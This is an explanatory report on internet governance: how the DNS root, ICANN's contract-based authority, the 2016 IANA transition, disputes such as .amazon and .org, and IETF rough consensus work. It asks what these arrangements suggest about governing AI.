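# Internet Governance as a Precedent for Governing AI

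## What is the internet's multistakeholder model?

The multistakeholder model is governance in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part in making or discussing decisions. The term usually describes the governance of the internet, which no single government, company or treaty organisation runs. A Californian nonprofit coordinates domain names, five regional associations hand out IP addresses, an open group of engineers writes the core technical standards, and a United Nations forum hosts much of the policy debate. The main rival is multilateral (or intergovernmental) governance, in which states decide and others at most advise or observe. Governments have argued over the two models since the early 2000s, and a similar argument has begun over AI.

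### What one web request depends on

Suppose someone types www.example.com into a browser. Computers find one another by number, so the browser first needs the numerical address (the IP address) of the machine that hosts the site. It sends the name to a resolver, a piece of software whose job is to look up such addresses. Conrad (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Root Server System*, a paper for the domain name body ICANN, sets out what happens when the resolver has no stored answers to draw on:

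1. The resolver sends the name to a root server. Root servers hold only a list of top-level domains (.com, .org, .ke and so on), so the reply is a list of the servers responsible for .com.
2. The resolver sends the same question to one of the .com servers, which returns the servers responsible for example.com.
3. A server for example.com returns the IP address of www.example.com.
4. The browser contacts that address and requests the page.

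This lookup system is called the domain name system, or DNS, and the master list at the top of it is called the root zone. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has coordinated the DNS since 1998.

Domain names work only if everyone uses the same list. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), a statement from the senior engineers who oversee the internet's design, explains that with two competing public root zones, two people could click on the same link and arrive at different sites. Their software would not detect the conflict, because a resolver accepts the first matching record it receives and has no means of choosing between rival definitions. Two authorities could split the job, with one handing out names with an odd number of letters and the other names with an even number, but they would then be following a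 single set of rules and creating a single name space.

Addresses have to be unique too, and the supply is finite. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran et al., 2013) describes a hierarchy for distributing them. Large blocks go from a global pool to five regional internet registries, which pass smaller blocks to local registries, typically internet providers, and these serve the customers. The regional registries cover Africa, the Asia-Pacific, North America, Latin America, and Europe with the Middle East. Each is a nonprofit association whose members elect its board. According to *Regional Internet Registries*, a page from the registries' coordinating body, the NRO, anyone can propose a change to a region's allocation policy, including non-members, and the regional community accepts or rejects it by consensus. A policy for the global pool has to pass in identical form in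 all five regions.

The browser and server also have to format their messages the same way and attach the same meaning to the same codes, such as the 404 that a server returns for a missing page. These rules are called protocols, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the core ones. It publishes each specification as a fixed document, while the growing lists of code values are kept in separate registries. The Internet Architecture Board describes this separation as traditional, although publishing the specifications and running the registries were closely linked jobs in the internet's earliest days.

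The IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, consist of maintaining the root zone, the top-level pool of addresses, and the protocol registries. Despite its name, IANA is "a role, not an organization", as Housley and colleagues put it. ICANN fills that role, now through an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers.

Two other bodies come up often in this history, though neither is involved in the web request. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency where states make decisions about telecommunications. It began in 1865 as a telegraph union and now manages, among other things, the sharing of radio spectrum and satellite orbits. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a UN forum where any group can discuss internet policy, but it makes no binding decisions.

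### Multistakeholder and multilateral governance

The most widely used definition of internet governance comes from the Tunis Agenda, which governments agreed in 2005 at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). Under this definition, governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply the "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape the internet.

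The last four words matter a good deal. The paragraph after the definition assigns the roles, giving states policy authority over public issues as their "sovereign right". The private sector and civil society each get an "important role", which is vaguer. The drafters also used both of the rival adjectives, so either camp could quote the text in its favor. They wanted international management of the internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and a few pages later they described the new IGF as "multilateral, multi-stakeholder, democratic and transparent".

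In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirmed the Tunis definition, made the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent and stated that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". States adopted it by consensus, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Yet the RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, says one of the resolution's achievements is that it favours "consolidating a multilateral approach".

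Part of the disagreement is about what needs governing. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Internet Governance System Map* (2023) divides the internet into physical infrastructure (cables, satellites), a logical layer (names, addresses, routing), applications, and content. Engineers have tended to define internet governance narrowly, as management of the infrastructure and the logical layer, while some governments prefer a broad definition that includes privacy, security and intellectual property. According to the Australian study, each side favours the definition that gives it more influence. Besides the usual multistakeholder and multilateral models, the study describes a third, unilateral governance, in which a state legislates alone and its laws have effects beyond its borders.

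### What is centralised, and what is not

Whether the internet is "centralised" depends on which part of it one has in mind, and on who would hold the centre.

The root zone is centralised in a single document of about 1,450 entries, according to APNIC's *The DNS root server system gets surprisingly few queries* (2025), which reports a talk by Jeff Osborn, president of the Internet Systems Consortium. Its distribution is shared among twelve independent organisations, which run the root servers, with 1,921 copies around the world. None of the twelve can alter an entry. The organisation behind a top-level domain sends any change to IANA, which authenticates it. A separate maintainer then signs the file cryptographically, and the operators publish it.

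Osborn's main point was that lookups rarely need the root. Resolvers store earlier answers, so more than 90% of lookups never leave the resolver, and only one in every 5,000 to 10,000 reaches a root server. That is still 50 to 100 billion a day, out of some 500 trillion. He concluded that the root is not a gatekeeper. He was speaking to government delegates at an ICANN meeting, and his own organisation is one of the twelve operators, so he had some reason to make the root sound harmless. Conrad points out that without the root's first referral, nobody could look up any name at all. Because stored answers expire, a top-level domain that vanished from the root's list would keep working for a while and then stop.

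This is why people fought for so long over the list, even though it is short. Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future of Tech Policy*, interviewed Milton Mueller, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who has studied these disputes for decades and took part in many of them. Mueller recalled that people saw the DNS as the "one centralized point of control", so the quarrel about domain names became one about who would control the internet.

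ICANN, a private organisation, has managed the internet's central list since 1998, and the United States supervised it until 2016. A number of governments wanted to move authority to an intergovernmental organisation, usually the ITU, a UN agency. Someone who opposes "centralising" the internet may be content with a private organisation holding the list and object only to a government or a UN agency holding it.

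Even the root's authority depends more on voluntary choices than a government's does. The Internet Architecture Board observed that whoever runs a resolver in effect chooses which root servers to trust. Operators all over the world choose the same ones because a different list would cut their users off from everybody else. This is a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by making the same choice and nobody gains by departing from it alone, so it needs very little policing.

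Outside the root zone, decisions are spread across many bodies. The IETF and several other groups set standards, five regions make their own address policy, and policy debate happens in the IGF, the ITU and dozens of other places. Laws on content and crime belong to states. The Tunis Agenda called on governments, in cooperation with others, to write legislation against cybercrime, and ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating content. A government can therefore block a gambling site or jail a fraudster without breaking with the multistakeholder model, which has never covered content or criminal law.

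### Mueller's objection

Mueller thinks people should stop using the word "multistakeholder". He made the case in a keynote speech in The Hague, published by the policy group he heads, the Internet Governance Project (2024). He says nobody used the term when ICANN and the regional registries were founded, and that people spoke of "privatization" instead. The blueprint was a 1997 Clinton administration policy paper that rejected top-down regulation and proposed letting a global internet community govern itself through private contracts. IETF participants represented themselves rather than organisations or "stakeholder groups", and ideas were supposed to be judged on merit.

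On this account, the label "multistakeholder" came from UN summits of the 1990s, which had begun to admit civil society groups, and the internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005 because it needed terms that governments at the World Summit would accept. The label was good diplomacy, but it hid how radical the arrangement was, since governments had become advisers to a private corporation on matters they regarded as theirs to decide.

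Mueller exaggerated when he told his audience that the word "multistakeholder" appears in no IETF document. Housley and colleagues used it in one in 2013, when they expected the address system to evolve in a "broad multi-stakeholder manner". That was fifteen years after ICANN's founding, so it doesn't undermine his point about the early years. A more serious problem is that the self-government he describes operated under American supervision from 1998 to 2016, which is most of its history. He concedes this and calls it a massive deviation from the plan, but anyone who cites ICANN as proof that private bodies can govern alone has to account for those years.

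The Australian Department of Infrastructure credits much of the internet's success to the multistakeholder model's openness to many voices. Mueller grants that multistakeholder rhetoric helped to loosen the hold of states between 2004 and 2016, but complains that any organisation can now call itself multistakeholder by inviting enough people. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society* makes a similar but milder point. Written by the lead author of the UN's 20-year review of the summit, almost a year after the review ended, it observes that most of the international bodies dealing with digital issues promise to involve every group, "though what that means can be unclear".

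Mueller's test is to ask who decides. Put to each of the bodies in turn, the question gets very different answers.

| Body | Who decides | Whom a decision binds |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Its board, largely on policies that its community develops; governments advise | Domain name companies, through contracts |
| Regional address registries | Participants in an open process, by consensus; elected boards oversee it | Holders of addresses, through service agreements |
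| IETF | Individual engineers, who represent only themselves | Nobody; adoption is voluntary |
| ITU | Member states | States that accept its treaties |
| IGF | Nobody; it only discusses | Nobody |
| National governments | Each state for itself | People and companies within its jurisdiction |

"Use the internet's model for AI" can mean at least two different proposals. One is a forum like the IGF, where everyone may speak but no action automatically follows. The other is a body like ICANN, which has real authority over something companies need and gives governments an advisory role. A forum would threaten nobody and may achieve little. A body like ICANN would require governments to give up power over a technology that many of them treat as a matter of national security. Evidence that one model works is not evidence that the other would, but the shared label makes them easy to confuse.

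Mueller doubts that the stronger version can be repeated for AI. He told the audience in The Hague that calls for global AI governance make him laugh because he cannot see where the leverage would come from. AI has no root zone, so nothing gives every developer and state a lasting interest in one shared institution. He is objecting to a single institution for all AI policy. Narrower bodies that each handle a specific problem might work better, and he expects much of digital governance to come from loose, overlapping networks of such bodies.

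Governments already face a choice about whether one body or many should govern AI and, if one, whether it should be a state, an intergovernmental organisation or a private organisation. The UN General Assembly resolution that renewed the internet's arrangements also welcomed a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", but that phrase does not specify who would make decisions. Each of these options has been tried or resisted in governing the internet. What that record can show about AI depends on how much of the outcome was due to the institutions and how much to a list that everybody needed to share.

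## How does ICANN govern without a treaty?

ICANN governs by contract. It has no treaty authority or police force, but it manages entry to the root zone, the master list of top-level domains. A company that wants to run a new top-level domain, such as .shop, must sign an agreement with ICANN before ICANN will arrange its entry in that list.

The company that signs becomes a registry operator. ICANN's *amazon Registry Agreement* (2019) defines this as the keeper of the master database of names under one generic ending, meaning one that doesn't belong to a country. The public usually buys names from other companies, called registrars. A registrar needs accreditation from ICANN and a further contract with each registry whose names it sells, as Amazon (2019) set out in the rules for its own domain. The buyer then accepts the registrar's terms. A rule in an ICANN agreement can therefore bind a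 bakery with a website without any parliament having to vote on it.

Money flows back to ICANN along the same chain. In *ICANN eyes more price hikes as it predicts dismal year for industry*, Murphy (2024) reported a draft budget of $142 million for fiscal year 2026, with $83.1 million of the funding coming from older generic domains, mainly .com.

Country-code domains such as .br and .ru are an exception. National operators run them under local arrangements, mostly without a contract of this kind. For these domains, ICANN mainly checks that a requested change comes from the right people in the country.

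### Who makes the rules

Registries and registrars promise in their contracts to follow policies that ICANN adopts later. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) set separate procedures for generic domains and country codes. Registries, registrars, businesses and noncommercial users draft policies for generic domains in the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), take public comments and vote. ICANN's Board must adopt any recommendation that a supermajority of the GNSO's council supports, unless more than two-thirds of the directors vote that it would be against the interests of ICANN or its community.

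Governments sit in the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), where their strongest instrument is consensus advice, meaning advice that no member government formally opposes. Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* summarises the present rules. The Board can reject such advice only with at least 60% of its votes, and it must then look for a solution that both sides can accept. If the talks fail, the Board may go ahead anyway. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* cites the Board's 2011 decision on .xxx, a domain for pornography, as proof that the Board can refuse governments.

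Under the formal rules, then, governments have slightly less influence than a united GNSO. But the Board has more to consider than the votes it needs to refuse them. BTW Media lists delay, repeated explanations, diplomatic friction and the risk that governments will pursue the same aim through national law, all of which can sway directors before they vote.

People who believe that ICANN has broken its own rules can start an Independent Review Process. According to ICANN's *Establishment of Standing Panel for Independent Review Process*, three panellists hear a claim that the Board or staff breached the Articles of Incorporation or Bylaws through an action or a failure to act. They don't judge whether the decision was wise. According to BTW Media's *IRP awards and the cost of making ICANN listen*, a finding of breach is binding, but the panel often has no power to grant the domain or cancel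 the contract in dispute.

### How the United States gave up control

The United States set up this arrangement and said from the start that its role would be temporary. In a policy statement of 10 June 1998, the Commerce Department committed to a transition that would let the private sector lead. ICANN was founded as a California nonprofit on 30 September 1998, and the American role lasted another 18 years.

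The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, held a contract with ICANN for the IANA functions and a separate agreement with Verisign. ICANN processed requests to change the root zone file, the NTIA authorised them, and Verisign made the edits. This was usually clerical work, but the NTIA could in principle withhold its approval or give ICANN's job to someone else, and no other government could do either.

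*Internet Governance* (Huston, 2025), a critical history by a veteran network engineer, calls industry self-regulation in these years something of a veneer over American oversight. People described this oversight as control or as a safeguard, depending on their politics. Proposals at the World Summit on the Information Society to put ICANN under a UN council failed.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively American agencies used the internet for surveillance. That made it much harder for the US government to pose as a neutral steward. That year ICANN, the regional address registries and the IETF issued the Montevideo Statement, which Huston reads as a call for the United States, ICANN's supervisor, to step back.

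On 14 March 2014, the NTIA announced the handover and asked ICANN to organise a plan for it. The plan needed broad community support and had to meet four conditions: support the multistakeholder model, keep the DNS secure and stable, meet the needs of those who use the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. The NTIA also said it would not accept a successor led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation, which ruled out the ITU. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, nevertheless welcomed the announcement.

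The US government's contract had been a crude check on ICANN, and something had to replace it. Georgia Tech professor Milton Mueller warned in CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy and that the internet community would have to supply "countervailing forces". The community spent much of the next two years designing them.

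The main invention was the Empowered Community, an association under Californian law. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* explains how it works. Five ICANN bodies take part: those for generic names, country codes and addresses, the At-Large committee for individual users, and the GAC. Together they formally appoint the directors, and they can recall the Board or reject some of its decisions, though the thresholds are deliberately high. The reformers also extended the review process, which already covered the Board, to the staff.

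Government influence was the most delicate part. A simple majority of the Board could reject GAC advice at the time, and a 2014 proposal would have raised the threshold to two-thirds, as CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Not to Adopt Proposed Amendment* (2014) recorded. The reformers settled on 60%, with safeguards. The community's working group on the reforms, CCWG-Accountability, had considered that the Board might have to arbitrate between governments that disagreed if the GAC switched to majority voting. The 60% threshold therefore applies only to advice without a formal objection. If the Empowered Community challenges a Board decision that carries out GAC consensus advice, the GAC may speak but its vote doesn't count, under a rule that ICANN (2016) called the "carve-out".

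The plan met fierce resistance in Washington. Congress had passed bipartisan resolutions in favour of the multistakeholder model, and one member said in a collection of statements published by ICANN (2014) that "under no circumstances" should the contract go to a government. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, an article about Mueller's book on the transition, summarises the opponents' argument that the United States had invented and paid for the early internet and had a duty to protect it from China, Russia and Iran. The Obama administration appealed to the same fear, arguing that an independent ICANN would better protect the internet from those governments because American control gave them a standing grievance.

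Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to stop the handover with a provision in a government funding bill, but Congress passed the bill without it in late September 2016. Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then sued in a federal court in Texas, but the judge declined to block the handover. The contract, which the government had extended by a year, lapsed, and from 1 October 2016 ICANN answered to no federal agency for the root zone.

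### .amazon: eight governments against one company

In April 2012 the retailer Amazon applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents, in a round that drew more than 1,900 applications. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its peoples. The application scored 41 out of 41 points in ICANN's initial evaluation, and "Amazon" was not on the list of geographic names that needed government support. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017), the ruling in the review that Amazon later brought, details this early history.

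In July 2013 the GAC issued consensus advice against the application, without giving reasons. Consensus was possible only because the United States had dropped its objection. Domain Incite's *Governments slammed for overreach as Amazon wins gTLD appeal* links that reversal to the announcement that the United States would give up its IANA role, but the announcement came eight months later. The Snowden disclosures, which began in June 2013, fit the timing better. On 14 May 2014 a committee acting for ICANN's Board accepted the advice and rejected the application.

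Amazon filed for review in March 2016 and won on 10 July 2017. Under the rules of the application round, consensus advice from governments created a "strong presumption" against a domain. The panel found that the Board's committee had treated this presumption as conclusive, and so had given governments a veto that ICANN's rules did not grant them. An ICANN executive had more or less admitted this when he testified that the bar for rejecting the advice was too high for the Board to meet.

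The panel also examined the governments' reasons and found that neither country had a legal right to the name. The one plausible argument was that environmental or indigenous groups might want .amazon someday, but nobody else had applied for it, Amazon had used its name for nearly two decades without evident harm to the region, and .amazonia was still free. One of the three panellists agreed with the outcome but thought his colleagues had exceeded their authority by also criticising the GAC's treatment of Amazon.

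The panel recommended that the Board "promptly re-evaluate" the applications, but it did not award Amazon the domain. ICANN had to pay the costs of the proceeding, about $320,000, including $163,045.51 to reimburse Amazon. Each side paid its own lawyers.

The company and the eight states of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization then spent nearly two years trying to negotiate. ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019) records the company's final offer, which was to give the organisation and its members nine names for non-commercial use and to block up to 1,500 culturally significant terms. The states wanted a share in governing the domain, including a committee where they could object to particular names. The company offered a joint steering committee, which the states said could only make suggestions.

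On 15 May 2019, ICANN's Board found no public policy reason to hold back Amazon's application for the .amazon domain. AFP's *'.Amazon' gives e-commerce giant its own internet domain* (2019) reported that Brazil's foreign ministry responded that the decision undermined the rights of sovereign states. *Amazon finally gets its dot-brands despite last-minute government plea* (Murphy, 2020) reported that Amazon signed its contract on 19 December 2019 and that the domain entered the root zone on 2 June 2020.

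The eight states still refuse to recognise the outcome. *Amazon governments not playing ball with Amazon's .amazon* (Murphy, 2022) reports that Brazil's representative told an ICANN meeting in June 2022 that the states had never consented to it and had declined the names on offer. Amazon was then using a handful of .amazon addresses to redirect people to amazon.com.

The states cited a passage in ICANN's Bylaws that makes governments responsible for public policy, and the company cited the Board's duty under ICANN's rules to decide for itself. The states would probably have won in a multilateral body, since for several years no government formally opposed them, but at ICANN they could only delay the company for years.

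### .org: a sale that ICANN blocked

The second case tested what ICANN could do with a contract clause. Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit, runs .org, which had more than 10.5 million registered names. On 13 November 2019, the registry and its parent, the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's development, announced the registry's sale to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion, according to Murphy (2020), in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*. Under the deal, the registry would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt.

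Under Section 7.5 of the .org contract, a change of control needed ICANN's written approval, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. On 30 April 2020, after about 30 briefings, the Board refused. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) objects that the registry would have to repay debt that served the investors and the Internet Society. It adds that Ethos had no record of running a registry and that ICANN could not find out exactly who owned what share of the deal. To reassure users, the buyers had promised a Stewardship Council with a veto over some policies, but the registry's own board would approve the council's members and ICANN would have to enforce the promise.

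Ethos complained of a "dangerous precedent". It had some reason to worry about the breadth of the test, since the Board weighed the "totality of the circumstances" and the public interest, which both leave a lot of discretion. But the case shows that ICANN can block a billion-dollar transaction even though no statute gives it that power.

But a state official had been pushing in the same direction. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's nonprofits, wrote on 15 April 2020 that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval", and threatened to take whatever action was necessary. The Board decided fifteen days later. The Board said the letter was one of several factors and not the deciding one. Outsiders cannot tell how it would have voted without the letter.

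Federal oversight of the root ended in 2016, but ICANN is still a Californian corporation. In 2025 Huston asked whether a president could use executive orders to turn American digital companies against foreign users. He was asking about American companies in general, but ICANN is also subject to American law.

### Ukraine: a request that ICANN refused

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke their security certificates, and shut down four root server sites in Moscow and Saint Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). Fedorov said he would separately ask RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw Russian members' IP addresses. His stated aim was to stop propaganda and disinformation.

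Marby refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* quotes him as saying that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions, that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative, and that acting on one country's request about another's domain would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. RIPE NCC took the same position on IP addresses.

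ICANN's David Olive told community leaders that no one actor can control the internet or shut it down, in a message that Peregrine (2022) passed on in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*. That is true of the internet as a whole, but it understates the power of the root zone, since deleting .ru there would in time have cut off access to .ru sites for most people. ICANN had no rule that permitted the deletion, and it would also have needed Verisign and the root server operators to cooperate.

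ICANN's refusal to remove .ru may have preserved its power to do so. If it had removed the domain for a good cause, every government with enemies would have had a reason to prepare its own root. Mueller cites the refusal as evidence that ICANN has stayed neutral under geopolitical pressure. The refusal also shows a limit, since ICANN could block a company's sale in the public interest but would not act against a state that had invaded its neighbour.

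### What does a winning claimant get?

Sophia Bekele is the best-known critic of the review process and also a party to one of its disputes. She runs DotConnectAfrica, which applied for .africa and lost. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID, she argues that claimants can prove a breach and still get nothing.

Bekele's main example is her own case. The GAC objected to her application without explaining why, ICANN accepted the objection, and in 2015 a panel found that ICANN had done so without proper inquiry. Her company did not get the domain. When it sued, the court barred the suit under judicial estoppel, which stops a party from taking contradictory positions, because the company's lawyers had told the panel that it had no other forum. Bekele alleges staff misconduct and says that her evidence was never tested at trial. She also cites other cases, including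 that of Dot Registry, which won its review and an order for $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp.

ICANN maintains that the panels' recommendations do not bind it. After the registrar Namecheap won a review over the .biz, .info and .org contracts, the Board acknowledged the findings, ordered repayment of the costs the panel had set and deferred the "non-binding recommendations" for further consideration. It was still considering them when it adopted ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024). Bekele says the contracts did not change.

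This can be defended on principle, because a panel that tests procedure has not established that the claimant deserves the domain. Murphy made this point about .gcc, saying that the applicant, a Bahraini company with no link to the Gulf Cooperation Council, could well win a review even though it had little claim to run the domain. Courts often send decisions back to government agencies in the same way.

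The .amazon case also weakens Bekele's strongest claim. She describes it as resolved "only after political intervention", but the Board had already approved Amazon's proposal in May 2019, six months before the United States withdrew its support for the other governments' position. Winning the review did help Amazon, but the case took almost three more years, and few claimants have Amazon's money. A smaller company may reasonably doubt that a review is worth the cost if the Board, having broken the rules, makes the second decision itself.

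Mueller writes that the story of the transition has a "moderately happy ending" and that governance by non-state actors now looks "clearly preferable to the alternatives". He criticises ICANN for cumbersome policymaking and a slow response to Europe's data protection law, and says the .org affair exposed questions about accountability and American jurisdiction. His judgment and Bekele's can both be right, because Mueller compares ICANN with control by governments while Bekele compares it with a court.

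Bekele's lesson for AI is that a new institution would need a forum that can examine staff conduct and hear the evidence. She was replying to Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who she thought was recommending ICANN as a template. Mok answered that he had meant ICANN could not be a model for AI, though it had at least included civil society from the beginning, unlike AI governance.

### ICANN in 2026

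In September 2024, ICANN named the first twelve members of a standing review panel, more than a decade after first promising one, according to *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges* (Murphy, 2024). None of the twelve came from Asia or Latin America.

Another check on ICANN, the periodic community reviews of its performance that the 2016 reforms wrote into the Bylaws, is on hold. The Board had been postponing these reviews by resolution, and in 2026 it wrote the pause into the Bylaws while the community works out a better system. *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures*, from the civil society project CADE, attributes the pause to overlapping reviews, overworked volunteers and a backlog of recommendations. On 1 June, the At-Large committee petitioned to reject the change. Eight days later, the Empowered Community Administration declared the rejection process over in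 its *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026).

ICANN is running its first general round of applications for new generic domains since 2012. CircleID reports that an outside panel checks every proposed name against the geographic rules and, where those rules require it, verifies that the relevant government supports the application or doesn't object. Country and territory names are not allowed.

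## How does the IETF get its standards adopted?

The IETF publishes specifications but has no contracts like ICANN's to enforce them, so network operators, software makers and equipment manufacturers decide for themselves whether to follow them. They usually do, because a network that departs from the shared protocols loses its connections to everyone else. The same pressure makes an adopted standard very hard to replace, even when the replacement comes from the IETF itself.

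The IETF grew out of the research community around ARPANET, the US Defense Department's experimental network. It started in January 1986 and opened to anyone interested within two years. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares internet protocols with newer ones for AI agents, notes that governments have no formal role in the IETF and no reserved seats. The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a mailing list and take part in the discussion.

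### From draft to standard

A proposal begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit. If enough people care about the problem, a working group takes up the draft and argues about it, mostly on a public mailing list. The chair issues a "last call" for objections once the text seems finished. The draft then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the senior engineers who manage the standards process. They hold another last call across the whole IETF and decide whether to approve the draft. An editor prepares the final text, the authors check it, and the editor publishes it as a numbered Request for Comments (RFC). ARPANET researchers chose that name to signal that nothing in their notes was official.

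Engineers also implement a standard while they are still debating it. If two of them interpret the draft differently, they soon find out because their programs fail to connect. According to the IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), engineers wrote dozens of implementations during the drafting of three recent standards for web traffic and encryption (HTTP/2, TLS 1.3 and QUIC), and used the test results to inform the designs.

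The later stages can be slow. They took eight and a half months for RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), a 19-page document that explains how the IETF makes decisions. It isn't a technical standard, and IESG's *Document Action* records that no working group produced it, but it still needed the steering group's approval. IESG's *Last Call* (2013) opened the draft to comments from the whole IETF on 7 October 2013. The editors received the approved text on 28 April 2014, according to the document history kept by the IETF (2014), and the final check ended on 23 June.

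### An objection needs an answer

The IETF has no members, and so no electorate to hold a proper vote, so it decides by "rough consensus". Resnick explains that the chair of a working group should look for objections rather than count supporters. Asking who could not live with option A brings out faults that might stop it from working, while asking whether everyone is happy with it invites complaints about taste. The group has to address each fault, either by changing the design or by deciding, with reasons, that the fix isn't worth making. In the second case, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy.

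Two imaginary cases show how far this is from majority rule. In the first, a hundred people say a protocol is ready, but a handful warn that it will congest the network and cannot slow down when it does. Nobody answers the warning, so there is no consensus. In the second, a few experts prefer a well-tested algorithm to an objector's more elegant one and explain why. The objector gets a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may then go ahead with the experts' choice because the hundred have added no argument.

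At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for the option they prefer. A hum shows roughly how much support each option has without producing a count that people can cite, and Resnick wants chairs to use it to start a discussion rather than end it. If two people agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, that doesn't count as consensus, because both problems remain in the design.

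All this depends heavily on the chair's judgement, although anyone who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal. Resnick also admits that much of what the IETF does had become hard to tell from voting. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), posted to a public list, objected that the draft was changing IETF practice rather than clarifying it, and that it should cite an older rule under which a group's "dominant view" prevails. The published version quotes the older rule and acknowledges that its own view is a change, but keeps that view. Under rough consensus, people who object are entitled to little more than an answer like this one.

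### Who leads and who has influence

The IETF doesn't elect its leaders either. Each year a lottery picks ten contributors to form the Nominating Committee, which fills the posts on the steering group, the Internet Architecture Board and the board of the company that handles the IETF's finances and legal affairs. One way to qualify for the draw is to attend three of the last five meetings. The lottery makes it hard for a company or faction to arrange who gets on the committee. If twenty eligible people petition to recall a leader, a second committee formed in the same way can remove that leader by a three-quarters majority.

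Anyone can take part in the IETF and nobody can buy a seat, but influence is less evenly spread. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Some concentration is normal wherever volunteers do the work, and the figure doesn't show whom these people worked for. But technology companies pay engineers to work on IETF standards full time, and contributors from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. Under the rules these engineers speak as individuals, though they may still know what their employers want.

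Rough consensus does little to stop well-funded companies from having more influence. It prevents a company from winning by sending a hundred salespeople to a mailing list, but the rules allow a company to send six good engineers and pay them to answer every message for three years. Someone from a small charity has the same right to speak, but needs the time and technical knowledge to raise an objection that the group must answer. Critics also complain that a confrontational style shuts out nonprofit organisations. And because the IETF has no national delegations, its procedures don't make up for a region that sends few people. Openness gives everyone a chance to stop a mistake if they can spot it and explain it, but this falls well short of equal influence.

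### Why people follow standards that nobody enforces

A protocol becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. The best evidence of its strength is the failure of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete alternative to the internet's protocols that the ITU's standards arm and the International Organization for Standardization developed in the 1980s. The European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC all backed OSI. But its committees tried to write full specifications before working software existed, and compromises between competing interests made the result so complicated that it was hard to build products that worked together. Universities were already using TCP/IP, the internet's basic pair of protocols. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, many of the OSI committees were organising their own work over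 TCP/IP email.

The internet spread partly through government funding and compulsion. The Defense Department paid for the early work on TCP/IP, and on 1 January 1983 ARPANET permanently switched off its older protocol, so everyone on that network had to adopt TCP/IP.

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, also needed help to spread. The IETF published the specification in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017. Websites didn't face the usual penalty for ignoring a standard, because an unencrypted site could still reach everybody, and the certificates needed for encryption were expensive and hard to install. HTTPS became widespread only after a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and easier to get, browsers began to warn users about insecure sites, and the US government required encryption on federal sites.

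### IPv6

IPv6 is the hardest case for voluntary adoption, because the IETF designed it to meet a real need, yet it has spread slowly. The internet's architects had assumed that every device would have its own IP address, but the existing version of the protocol, IPv4, has room for only about four billion addresses. IPv6 has room for vastly more. The IETF settled on its basic design in 1994 and published the first complete specification in December 1998. According to *Whatever happened to IPv6?* (Huston, 2025), nobody in the early 1990s could imagine the transition taking more than five years. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (Michaelson, 2026) reported in April 2026 that around half of Google's users were reaching its services over IPv6.

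APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains why each company had little reason to adopt IPv6. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4. The two versions are not compatible, so an operator that adopted IPv6 had to pay to run both, and in return got some protection against a future address shortage. A coordination problem also kept everyone stuck on IPv4, because the value of moving depended on what others did. Application developers saw no point in supporting IPv6 before operating systems did, operating system makers saw none before internet providers did, and the providers were waiting for applications.

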